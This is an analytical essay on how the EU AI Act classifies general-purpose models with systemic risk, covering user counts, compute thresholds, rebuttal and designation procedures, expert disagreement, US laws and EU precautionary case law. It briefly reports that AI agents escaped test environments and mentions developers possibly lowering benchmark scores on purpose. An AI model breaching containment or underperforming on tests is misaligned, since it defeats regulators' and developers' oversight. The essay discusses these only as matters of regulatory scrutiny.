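Under the proposal, every company that gives people access to a general-purpose model above a certain scale would report its monthly users. This includes cloud platforms and app makers as well as developers. Each would send three figures for each model:

- registered users who sent more than a set number of requests through an app or website
- unique internet addresses that did so without registering
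- registered users who did so through an API, the connection that lets other software call the model

The regulator would add up the figures for each model. Röttger and colleagues expect the reporting threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies. Reach would affect a model's classification only if the model had perhaps millions of users. They advise collecting figures for several months before setting either threshold, because nobody knows how many people in the EU use each model.

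An API count on its own can be far too low. If a software company with 200,000 customers calls a model from one account, the platform that runs the model counts one user. The proposal corrects for this by having the software company report its own customers too. But if the minimum for reporting is 2,000 customers, 500 small companies with 1,900 customers each would not report, and the total would omit 950,000 customers.

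The user count would include some people more than once, for instance if they used the same model through a chatbot, a search engine and an office program. Röttger and colleagues expect this double counting to have a negligible effect. That is doubtful for a model that many companies build on, which is the type of model for which a reach criterion matters most.

The study rejects surveys as a way to count a model's users because people often know which chatbot they use but not which version of which model is behind it. It also rejects public signs of popularity, such as download counts and social media mentions, because they don't show how many people in the EU use a model in a given month. Only the companies have that information, and the study leaves open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand it every month.

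### What user numbers leave out

The measure doesn't account for what people do with a model. Röttger and colleagues assume that a regulator can't see the content of requests, so five million people asking for poems count the same as five million asking how to vote. Google made much the same objection in 2023. This objection is less damaging to a measure of bias than to a general measure of risk, since a model's biases can show up in its responses to many kinds of request. Still, a model that millions of people use only to complete code probably has little influence on their politics.

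Counting only direct users causes a bigger problem. If 3,000 recruiters use a model to screen two million applicants, its reach is 3,000. The applicants are the people it can harm, but they aren't counted because they don't use it themselves. A model could screen half the job applicants in Europe and still have far fewer than the millions of users that might make its reach matter. Röttger and colleagues also leave out the use of models in critical settings such as hospitals and financial systems.

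The rules for high-risk systems partly fill this gap, because each screening tool's provider must assess the tool. But each provider examines only its own product, so the rules don't cover errors that add up when many tools share a model. A regulator could ask providers of high-risk systems which model they use and roughly how many people their systems' decisions affect. This would come closer to measuring how many people a shared flaw affects than counting recruiters does, and there are far fewer such providers than chatbot users.

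The duties that follow classification also don't fit the harm very well. For example, protecting a model's weights from theft does nothing about stereotypes in the stories it writes. Röttger and colleagues found that, in the third draft of the Code of Practice, the four risks providers must always assess all come from frontier capabilities, while discrimination and risks to democracy are secondary. They still consider the duties broad enough to apply, for example because a provider's risk report can include tests for bias. A provider classified for its reach would then mainly do work meant for another type of danger, plus some bias tests that the Commission could perhaps have requested with less effort.

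### Internal models and open weights

A model used only inside its developer has almost no reach. According to Andrš (2026), *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, OpenAI's report on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". Such a model has no registered business users. The proposal by Röttger and colleagues covers private access within companies, so it would count the employees who use the model, but even a very large developer employs far fewer than a million people.

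User counts also don't measure how intensively a developer uses a model. A team of 50 researchers could run 10,000 copies of a model day and night and still count as 50 users. Andrš warns companies against assuming that a model they never sell is outside the rules, even though the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. Whether the rules cover such models is especially important, in Andrš's view, where AI systems help to develop their own successors.

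Open-weight models may have many users whom nobody can count, because anyone can download the weights and run the model without registering. The threshold of 10,000 registered business users is therefore a poor measure of how widely these models are used. Download counts are unreliable, since one download may serve a company with 50,000 employees, and a single developer's software may download the same model hundreds of times while testing. They also don't show when people stop using a model.

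Röttger and colleagues would count people who use open models through websites, cloud platforms and company networks. They would leave out individuals who run a model only for themselves, because they don't expect these users to make a difference when the total has to reach millions. This is a sensible way to estimate bias across society, but it also leaves out anyone who runs a model privately to remove its safeguards, and one such user may be enough to cause harm.

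A regulator would also have to decide which users to count towards which model. Thousands of companies adjust open models, and under the one-third rule few of them become providers themselves. If all their customers count towards the original model, its developer could become subject to systemic-risk duties because of products it doesn't know about. Counting each adjusted version separately might instead keep a model with many millions of users below the user threshold.

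### Technological neutrality and agents

Meyers and colleagues prefer user numbers to training compute, despite these problems. They appeal to technological neutrality, the principle that a law should set the same requirements whatever technical method a company chooses. The Act's original rules for AI systems follow this principle because they depend on a system's purpose, but the compute threshold does not. A company can cross the threshold by training its model for longer, but may stay below it by distilling a larger model to get the same improvement, even though the smaller model may inherit some of the larger one's dangers.

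They also object that a compute threshold leads companies and the AI Office to spend time calculating training compute instead of examining what the model does, and that companies may arrange training to stay below the limit. They write that user numbers are also imperfect, but are neutral, easier to measure and "much harder to game". They expect the compute threshold to matter less as the AI Office gains experience and learns to classify models on better evidence.

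The claim about neutrality is sound because counting users doesn't depend on a model's design, but the claim about measurement is harder to accept. Röttger and colleagues needed three figures from hundreds of companies and still couldn't count everyone. Amazon and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported the project, although CERRE states that they are not responsible for its contents. Because both companies host other developers' models, they would have to report user numbers under the Joint Research Centre proposal, so a preference for counting users doesn't obviously serve their interests.

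AI agents are Meyers and colleagues' second reason to doubt thresholds based on the model. The business or person that deploys an agent sets its goals and decides which tools and data it can use. An agent with permission to make payments and delete files can do much more damage than the same agent limited to reading a calendar. Meyers and colleagues conclude that the risk may come from the deployer as much as from the provider, whereas the Act places most duties on providers. Applying the compute threshold to agents "would not meaningfully capture" which of them are dangerous.

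One agent's tasks can also fall into different categories under the Act. An office agent might write a poem for a colleague and later rank job applicants. Under the Commission's draft, a general assistant whose provider doesn't exclude high-risk uses is high-risk whatever task it is doing. Meyers and colleagues had foreseen that strict rules would extend to harmless tasks in this way. Mondaq reports that the draft also treats several connected agents as one system if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose, which stops a company from avoiding the high-risk rules by splitting a screening tool into parts that each seem harmless.

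Because an agent's behavior is hard to predict, Meyers and colleagues want more emphasis on monitoring after release and on sharing information about incidents. That would help when one company has discovered a flaw that hundreds of others have missed.

### Dangers that come before any downstream use

Neither user numbers nor deployment choices can identify a dangerous model before people use it. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, releases it in April and has two million users in the EU by July. With monthly reports, the regulator would learn in August that the model had passed a trigger of two million users, seven months after training ended. If someone had stolen the weights in February, the model would have had almost no users at the time.

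Developers also can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. If an open model turns out to be good at finding flaws in hospital software after a million people have downloaded it, a classification based on those downloads would come too late to require safety tests before release. The model involved in the Hugging Face break-in had no outside customers, so there was no ordinary deployer whose choices the law could have regulated.

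This reply applies to dangers that a few people, or the model itself, can cause. It applies only weakly to the harms that Röttger and colleagues describe. A stereotype in a story does no damage until someone reads it, so a regulator can wait until the model has readers. For theft of the model's weights, weapons and loss of control, the developer has to act first. An employer can limit what its own agent does, but it can't guard weights on the developer's servers or decide how the developer tests its next model.

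## Rebutting the presumption and designating other models

The compute threshold covers some models that are well behind the frontier and misses efficient models that have reached it. *Article 52* (European Commission, official online text) provides a remedy for each error. A provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk category, and the Commission can designate a model that the threshold misses.

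### Notification

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the provider must file its notification through EU SEND, a secure document platform, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or expecting to cross it.

A provider gains little by not telling the Commission about a model that meets the condition. If the Commission finds out, it can designate the model and fine the provider. The stricter duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, not from the date of the decision.

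Under Article 52(2), a provider presents any objection with its notification. The Commission expects providers to notify before the main training run, so a provider may have to argue about the abilities of a model it hasn't trained yet.

### What the provider has to show

The rebuttal in Article 52 doesn't match the presumption in Article 51. Article 51(2) presumes that a model above the threshold has high-impact capabilities, so the obvious reply is that it lacks them. Article 52(2) instead lets the provider argue that its model meets the requirement but "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks, because of "its specific characteristics". On a literal reading, a provider making this argument has already conceded that its model is among the most advanced and disputes only the danger. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, which covers this procedure, goes further than Article 51 and presumes systemic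 risk once a model meets the threshold.

The European Commission's guidelines allow both arguments. A provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, without discussing harm. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to those capabilities, so a model without them can't pose it.

A provider can also concede that its model is at the frontier but argue that it is low-risk. This argument fits the wording of Article 52(2) best, but the guidelines contain no example of a model for which it would succeed. A leading video generator that can't write code or answer chemistry questions might be a candidate, although the Commission could reply that convincing fake videos can be used for large-scale manipulation.

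The guidelines rule out arguments based on mitigations that the provider has made or plans to make, because the model still poses risks that somebody must keep assessing. In practice, this largely means that models are classified by their risk before mitigation. It is less clear whether leaving virology out of the training data counts as a mitigation or as one of the model's "specific characteristics". The provider would do better to present the omission as evidence of weak capability, since the Commission asks about data selection under that heading, but a gap in virology alone wouldn't make a leading general model mediocre.

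### Evidence and the standard of proof

A provider arguing that its model has weak capabilities should submit benchmark results, or forecasts based on smaller models if training isn't finished. The Commission strongly advises adding any other information relevant to the model's capabilities, such as its architecture, number of parameters, training techniques, expected use of tools and the amount of text it can handle at once. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP starts with a stronger case than one at 10^26.

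A provider's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so raising some doubt isn't enough. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the guidelines with an earlier working paper, confirms that the provider bears the burden. The standard resembles one in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. In 2023 the Commission rejected ByteDance's arguments under that law for TikTok but accepted those for Gmail and Outlook.com, so providers can meet a standard of this kind.

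But providers don't know what score would be low enough to rebut the presumption. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, calls the criteria "qualitative and discretionary" and points out that the Commission has broad leeway to decide which models are the most advanced.

Article 3(64) gives no date for the comparison, but under the guidelines the Commission asks whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. This disadvantages a provider that notifies early. Suppose the frontier stands at 160 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a developer expects its model to reach 155 when training ends in six months. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year, as Epoch estimates, it will by then be at 167, which is 12 points ahead of the model. On a strict reading,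 though, the Commission would compare the forecast of 155 with today's 160.

### The Commission's decision

Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its reply and give it access to the file. It must give reasons whether it accepts or rejects the arguments. But Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the provider must comply with the stricter duties until the Commission accepts its arguments.

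If the Commission accepts the rebuttal, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but the decision isn't final. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it discovers that the decision relied on wrong or incomplete information. The Commission can then reverse the decision, and it can also designate the model later on other grounds.

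The procedure handles ageing models badly. Article 52(5) lets a provider request reassessment only for a model that the Commission has designated. If a model was at the frontier when its provider notified in 2025 but dozens of others have overtaken it by 2027, neither Article 52 nor the guidelines give the provider an express right to reopen the classification. A provider that first notified the same model in 2027 could compare it with the 2027 frontier. Providers of models from before August 2025 may benefit from this, because they have until August 2027 to comply.

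### An inefficient model above the threshold

Boulder is a hypothetical model that its developer plans to train with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, using an outdated architecture and poorly chosen training text. Small trial versions suggest that the finished model will be 25 points behind the current leaders on Epoch's index, a gap of nearly two years of progress.

The developer completes its compute estimate on 5 January, so it must notify the Commission by 19 January. Training runs at a steady rate from 1 February to the end of May and passes 10^25 FLOP around 1 April, when the stricter duties presumably begin. In June the developer sends the Commission the final scores, which match the forecast, and on 1 September the Commission accepts its arguments. By then the developer has been subject to the stricter duties for five months, although its model was never near the frontier.

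Boulder has a strong case because the gap is wide and its compute is only twice the threshold. The Commission would still have good reason to wait for the finished model, since small trial runs are poor predictors of performance on individual tasks. It could also run the benchmarks itself to check that the developer hadn't deliberately lowered the scores. If reinforcement learning later raised the model's scores by 20 points, the developer would have to notify the Commission again.

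A successful rebuttal wouldn't prove that Boulder is harmless. A model that is poor at most things but unusually good at finding software flaws could leave the high-impact category because its average performance is low. The company might also not want to succeed, because it would have to convince the Commission that its expensive new model is mediocre while telling customers that it is highly capable.

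### Designation and the scientific panel

To designate a model below the threshold, the Commission has to show that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities. Annex XIII lists the criteria for this decision without ranking or weighting them, and the Commission can amend them by delegated act.

The Commission can start the designation process on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. Article 52(4) refers to alerts under Article 90(1)(a), which covers models that the panel has reason to suspect of posing a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel also advises the AI Office on classification and evaluation methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. After an alert, the Commission "may" designate the model but doesn't have to.

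The stricter duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of the designation. After six months, the provider can ask for reassessment if it has objective, detailed and new reasons, such as evidence that other models have become far more capable. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

### A distilled model below the threshold

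Pebble, another hypothetical model, was trained on text generated by a much larger model. Generating that text and training Pebble took 10^24 FLOP in total, a tenth of the threshold, yet Pebble matches the leading models on every major benchmark.

According to the guidelines, the stricter duties apply from the moment a model has high-impact capabilities, so they arguably already apply to Pebble's developer. But the guidelines require a developer to notify the Commission only if its model meets one of the compute thresholds, and Pebble doesn't. The developer can also easily persuade itself that the duties don't apply.

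Suppose the developer publishes Pebble's weights on 1 March. In April a company that builds on the model tells the AI Office how capable it is. The office requests information, tests the model and consults the panel, and the Commission designates Pebble on 1 October. By then the developer has gone seven months without clear duties to test for systemic risks or report serious incidents, and anyone who wanted the weights has been able to download them.

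Meanwhile, the frontier has risen by about eight points on Epoch's index, and Pebble may no longer match the best models. The developer can use this to contest the designation, since the guidelines fix a date for the comparison only when a provider rebuts the presumption. If the Commission designates the model anyway, the developer can request reassessment from 1 April of the following year. By then, the frontier will have risen by about 15 points since Pebble's release. Because the definition is relative and the procedure is slow, Pebble could face stricter duties for little more than six months, all after the period when it was most capable relative to other models.

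If millions of people in the EU use Pebble, the Commission could avoid part of this problem by relying on the model's impact. It could also compare Pebble with the leading models at the time of its release, which would be sensible because the copies in circulation don't become less capable when a better model appears.

DeepSeek's models raised the same issue in practice. In spring 2025, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier acknowledged that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute, and said that benchmarks should supplement the threshold. Pinsent Masons, which reported his comments in *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, thought the Commission was highly likely to consider DeepSeek for designation, however much compute its models had used.

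### The record to December 2026

News coverage up to early December 2026 shows no designation of DeepSeek or any other model under the AI Act, and no qualified alert from the scientific panel. This doesn't prove that the Commission has ignored efficient models, because it gained its full enforcement powers only in August and may be examining some of them confidentially.

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission's pages on the panel and on filing documents don't mention such a list, and it is unclear whether one exists elsewhere. The pages also don't state how many providers have notified a model or tried to rebut the presumption. Providers submit both kinds of filing through EU SEND, which keeps them confidential, so a provider could have successfully rebutted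 the presumption without outsiders knowing.

In 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. This designation is easy to confuse with those under the AI Act, but it falls under the Digital Services Act, which sets extra rules for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had reported about 159 million for ChatGPT's search function. Both laws use the term "systemic risks", but the Digital Services Act classifies a service by its number of users and doesn't decide the status of the models behind it.

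The AI Office's known enforcement so far concerns the conduct of companies already in the category. In November, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that the largest developers had answered the August requests about testing and monitoring, and that the office was analysing their replies (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The office must therefore have a working view of which providers these are, even if it hasn't published one.

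On 6 November the office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments. It asked for every instance of a model breaching containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. The scientific panel contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Virkkunen said the Commission always begins with requests for information but can open investigations. ECO reported no formal investigation at that point.

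### Staff and expertise

The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026 for two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). When they met on 23 November, they were still working out the scope of their first projects on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. It is unsurprising that the panel had issued no alerts by then.

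The AI Office's safety team of 38 is mainly responsible for evaluating models, although *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 for the evaluation unit. Another 34 people work on regulation and compliance, according to Soares. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the office as a whole, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for strong enforcement, told Soares that with so few people the office should focus on the few providers with the most capable models.

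If a full evaluation took four people three months (an invented figure), a team of 38 working on nothing else could complete 38 a year, not many more than Epoch AI's 2025 count of models above the threshold. Touzet's advice makes sense for a small office, but it leaves little time to look for models like Pebble. Outside evaluators could help. The Commission has drafted rules for selecting and involving them, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

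### Speed and the burden of proof

For models above the threshold, the burden of proof is on the right party. The provider knows how it trained the model and can test it for a tiny fraction of what the training cost. Delay is tolerable because the public is protected while the Commission decides. But the provider can fairly complain that it has to prove its model isn't among the most advanced without knowing what level of capability counts as most advanced. The Commission could fix this by publishing a reference model and a set of tests.

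For a model below the threshold, the Commission has to notice the model, gather evidence about it and make the case for designating it, even though it knows less about the model than the developer does. Any delay leaves the public without the stricter protections. Virkkunen admitted in November that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, although the companies involved had a legal duty to report them. It is likely to learn even later about a capable model whose developer has no duty to report anything.

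The Commission could shift part of this burden without lowering the threshold for the full duties. Providers of general-purpose models must document their test results and show them to regulators on request, except for some open-source releases. The AI Office could routinely request these results from every provider whose model exceeds 10^24 FLOP and examine only the models that score near the frontier. Many efficient models, possibly including DeepSeek's, would be exempt as open-source releases, but the office can download and test them itself.

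## Whether the thresholds rest on scientific agreement

Recital 111, which wants thresholds to be strong predictors, also asks the AI Office to engage with scientists, industry and civil society, according to the text in *AI Act Documents*. Whether scientists agree with the compute threshold depends on which of four propositions they are asked about:

1. Models trained with more compute are, on average, more capable.
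2. 10^25 FLOP is the right place for the threshold.
3. Models with greater general capability are also better at dangerous tasks.
4. Models that are better at dangerous tasks cause more harm.

A researcher could accept that compute predicts average capability and reject everything else on the list.

### What expert bodies have said

The Joint Research Centre began studying the Act's rules for general-purpose models after the Council and Parliament had agreed on them in December 2023. In an internal report for the centre in 2024, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave preliminary findings on compute, generality, capabilities and systemic risk, and concluded that more scientific work was necessary. The centre then set up a pool of 15 outside experts, who worked from September 2024 to June 2025. In a note introducing the experts' six studies, including the one by Erben and colleagues, the editors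 describe the subjects as complex issues "where a clear scientific consensus has yet to be established". Those subjects range from user numbers to safety tests, so the note doesn't show which of the four propositions the experts dispute.

Two international assessments give more detail, but neither makes policy recommendations, so neither endorses a particular threshold. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and organisations, including the EU. A panel of 40 scientists and other experts, whose mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement, wrote the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The two groups aren't fully independent, since Yoshua Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the second.

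#### Compute and average capability

Experts come closest to agreeing on the link between compute and capability. Bengio and colleagues write that more compute lets developers train larger models on more data, which improves performance on various tasks. They add that since early 2025 the gains have come increasingly from later stages of training and from extra computation when a model answers. Erben and colleagues consider compute the best proxy available before release, while Hobbhahn and colleagues write that predicting capability from scaling laws is "still elusive".

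These statements are compatible, since a trend across many models needn't hold for each one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that some researchers want thresholds that combine several measures because scaling laws are only observed patterns.

#### The choice of 10^25

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, finds "a clear lack of consensus" about compute thresholds in general and describes three camps. One, which includes Heim and Koessler, supports well-designed compute thresholds. A second, which includes Hooker, considers them poor proxies for risk and would avoid them. The third, which includes Bommasani's own earlier work, would use compute only alongside measures closer to risk. He cites only a handful of papers, which is enough to show that the camps exist but not how many researchers belong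 to each.

Researchers who want a compute threshold disagree widely about where to set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four specify amounts of training compute, from 10^22 to 10^27 FLOP, a 100,000-fold range. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls three assumptions behind the EU threshold "problematic": that regulators can obtain reliable compute figures, that 10^25 FLOP meaningfully separates riskier models from safer ones, and that it will continue to do so.

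Bengio and colleagues warn that computation at the time of use may make training thresholds less effective. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither the EU threshold nor its former US counterpart attaches any duty to this computation.

#### General capability and dangerous capability

Governments have endorsed a version of this link. The Bletchley Declaration, which the EU and 28 countries signed in 2023, states that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". Bengio and colleagues give reasons to take this diplomatic statement seriously. A system that writes working code can also help write malware. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

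They also describe capabilities as "jagged", meaning that a model may do well at one hard task and fail at an easier one. Particular abilities can appear suddenly, and researchers disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are. Experts therefore have good reason to expect more dangerous abilities among leading models, but not to infer a particular ability from a general score. The *International AI Safety Report* does not prove that most danger comes from the frontier, because its scope is deliberately limited to risks that arise there.

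#### Dangerous capability and harm

The experts agree mainly that they can't measure this link well. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release tests don't reliably predict a model's real-world usefulness or risk. They are uncertain whether AI will help attackers more than defenders in cybersecurity, and find it hard to judge how far practical obstacles still hold back people who want biological weapons. Their evidence ends in December 2025, before AISI's most striking results on simulated networks, but those results don't measure how many real attacks succeed either.

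In July 2026 the United Nations panel called evaluation methods underdeveloped and the institutions for independent assessment "embryonic". It also gave an example of why capability and harm can diverge. The same chatbot that saves a doctor time on paperwork may also give a patient diagnostic advice, where a mistake can have grave consequences.

#### Why nobody has counted opinions

When Bommasani wrote, before the UN panel existed, he knew of no established process for forming scientific consensus on AI policy. He wants NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning research conference, to hold debates and survey its participants, as language technology researchers did on other controversial questions in 2022. A survey that asked only whether compute thresholds are a good idea would not be very useful, because someone who accepts the first proposition but rejects the 10^25 threshold could honestly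 answer either way.

His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors reach agreement through discussion instead of voting, use fixed terms for levels of likelihood, and record dissent. He acknowledges the criticism that IPCC authors, in seeking consensus, tend to concentrate on expected outcomes and may leave out extreme ones. A threshold for systemic risk largely concerns extreme outcomes, so a lack of consensus about them would be a poor reason to ignore them. The UN panel may fill part of the gap, and the United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027.

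### Facts and purposes

Some of the disagreement over where to set the threshold would remain even with perfect evidence. Suppose two experts agree that 50 models were trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and that two of those models could seriously help an attacker. One expert wants the threshold at 10^25 because they think missing those two models would be worse than assessing 48 harmless ones. The other prefers 10^26 and would look for the two models by other means. The experts agree on the facts but disagree about which error matters more, which no experiment could settle.

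Erben and colleagues similarly write that several of the questions they address, including which models the threshold should capture and when to update it, are hard to answer "from a purely scientific perspective" because the answers depend on the regulation's goals. They also acknowledge that they drew partly on informal conversations with AI company employees because the companies publish so little, and that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

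The proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* also differ in purpose. Some of their thresholds would prohibit training, and others would only require a licence or monitoring. Two proposals would permit training above 10^25 FLOP under supervision and prohibit it above 10^27, while a third would prohibit it above 10^25. These numbers alone don't show that the third group considers models a hundred times as dangerous, since it may tolerate less risk. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for being able to pause AI development, defends compute as a "pragmatic, albeit indirect" proxy because tests for dangerous abilities can miss failures nobody has thought of.

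Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want regulators to formally separate the two kinds of question. A public authority would first set an acceptable probability of failure, and engineers would then test whether a system stays below it. They complain that no major AI framework, including the AI Act, defines acceptable risk in numbers. Their statistical method suits accidental errors in systems such as automatic brakes, and they don't claim that it measures deliberate misuse. It therefore can't quantify most of the dangers that motivated the 10^25 threshold, but dividing the work between a public authority and engineers is still useful.

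Differences in terminology can also be mistaken for disagreements about facts. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" to mean the effects of widespread AI use on jobs and human autonomy, and they note that the AI Act uses the term differently. Their findings on systemic risks are therefore little evidence of whether the 10^25 threshold identifies models that could help with an attack.

### Thresholds in US law

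American lawmakers have mostly chosen a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report safety-test results for models trained with more compute than that. The order set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which would have covered the largest version of ESM3. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone could learn much from how it worked.

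California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses both compute and company size. Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish basic information about it at release and report critical safety incidents. If they and their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, they must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes a similar approach, and Illinois's SB 315 also has a revenue test.

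| Rule | Training compute | Company test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | In force |
| US executive order | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological sequence models | None | Revoked |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

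Llama 3.1 405B lies between the EU threshold and the general American ones, while DeepSeek's R1 is below them all.

The repetition of 10^26 is weak evidence of scientific agreement because the later uses of the figure were not independent. State legislators already knew of the federal order, and Erben and colleagues referred to it when they recommended the same figure.

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in absolute terms, as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This specifies the harm much more clearly than Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act does, although SB 53 still selects models by compute. California also requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. Article 51(3) of the EU Act requires the Commission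 to amend the threshold when necessary but sets no date for checking whether an amendment is needed.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Bommasani suggests that policymakers consider thresholds based on an organisation's properties. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan developed this idea in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They would regulate frontier developers as companies, identifying them by a measure such as yearly spending on AI research and development. Banking supervision is somewhat similar, because supervisors examine how a bank manages its overall risk as well as its individual products.

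The best argument for the proposal is that many of the dangers come from what a developer does across all its models. One security team protects the weights of every model, and the same managers decide how much testing is enough and who may use unreleased systems. A supervisor of the company could ask about an internal model, such as the one involved in the Hugging Face break-in, without first working out how much computation went into it or whether it counts as a new version of an older one. The company would also stay covered if it developed a smaller, more efficient model.

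The main objection is that a small company can train a dangerous model. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run at about $7 million in chip rental, which a company with far less than $500 million in revenue could afford. If it published the weights, people could misuse them however small the company was. Spending is also another proxy for risk, since a large company may spend billions on AI for advertising and never train a frontier model.

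A law could use both a compute test and a revenue test, as California's SB 53 partly does. But SB 53 applies its revenue test only to developers that have already crossed the compute threshold, so the revenue test reduces the burden on small companies without covering efficient models that fall below that threshold. To cover those models, the law would have to apply when a developer met either test. The Commission probably couldn't make that change in the EU by delegated act, because Article 51(3) lets it adjust thresholds for models, not create a new category of regulated company.

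### What EU law requires when evidence is incomplete

Under the precautionary principle, EU institutions may regulate a serious risk without scientific consensus, while it is still uncertain whether the danger exists or how large it is. The EU courts have worked out the conditions for doing so mostly in cases about health and the environment.

The leading case, *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99), concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. The Council withdrew the drug's authorisation in 1998 because resistant bacteria might pass from animals to people and make related human medicines less effective. Pfizer pointed out that the EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health. In 2002 the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld the ban anyway.

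The judges accepted that the institutions could act without conclusive proof, but required the available scientific data to support the risk adequately. A purely hypothetical risk isn't enough, and the institutions can't insist on zero risk. The court also split risk assessment between public authorities, who decide what level of risk society should accept, and scientific experts, who assess how likely and how serious the harm is. The experts' advice should be excellent, independent and transparent. An authority may depart from it, but must give reasons backed by evidence of comparable scientific quality. The ban included a duty to re-examine it by the end of 2000.

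Proportionality is a separate requirement. A measure must be suitable for its aim and no more burdensome than necessary, and its disadvantages must not be out of proportion to that aim. When lawmakers make complex political and technical choices, the courts intervene only if the result is manifestly inappropriate.

Two later cases show that EU institutions can act without proof of harm but must still assess the consequences. *Afton Chemical* (C-343/09, 2010) was about a numerical limit on manganese in fuel, which lawmakers had imposed while the Commission developed a method for testing the additive that contained it. The Court of Justice upheld the limit although the evidence of harm was uncertain. In *BASF Agro* (T-584/13, 2018), the General Court annulled restrictions on fipronil, an insecticide suspected of harming bees, because the Commission hadn't assessed the consequences of acting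 compared with not acting.

### How the presumption would fare in court

The time limit for challenging the AI Act directly has passed, but a provider fined by the Commission could still argue in court that the presumption at 10^25 floating-point operations is unlawful. Judges would have to extend the case law on the precautionary principle to a new subject, which would be easier for weapons and attacks on hospitals than for stereotypes in stories.

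The Commission's best argument would be that the presumption only requires a provider to investigate and reduce risks that other evidence makes plausible, without banning anything. The provider can also try to rebut it. EU chemicals law uses quantity in a similar way. A company that makes or imports more than ten tonnes of a substance a year generally has to produce a chemical safety report, even though tonnage doesn't determine how poisonous the substance is. The Commission could add that benchmarks can't be run until a model exists, so a less burdensome alternative wouldn't give the same early warning.

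Hacker and colleagues read Article 51 in a way that would also help the Commission. They argue that a model must both have high-impact capabilities and present systemic risk as the Act defines it. If so, the presumption covers only capability, where the scientific support is strongest, and the provider can dispute the systemic risk separately.

The provider's best argument would be that the 10^25 threshold was set without a prior scientific assessment. *Pfizer* requires such an assessment before the measure, and the Joint Research Centre began its study only after the negotiators had agreed on the number. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment accompanied a draft with no rules for general-purpose models, so it could hardly have justified a threshold for them. The provider could add that the threshold covers Llama 3.1 405B but not the stronger R1, and that the right to rebut the classification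 is a weak safeguard because the Commission has no deadline for its decision.

That argument would probably not succeed against the original choice. In a 2019 case on firearms (C-482/17), the Court of Justice held that lawmakers may sometimes skip an impact assessment if they have enough other information. In December 2023, the AI Act's lawmakers knew that only a few models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and that those models were among the most capable. They had less evidence that these models were the most dangerous, but the duties they imposed were mostly to find out whether the models were dangerous. On these facts, the threshold was a rough choice but hardly a manifestly inappropriate one.

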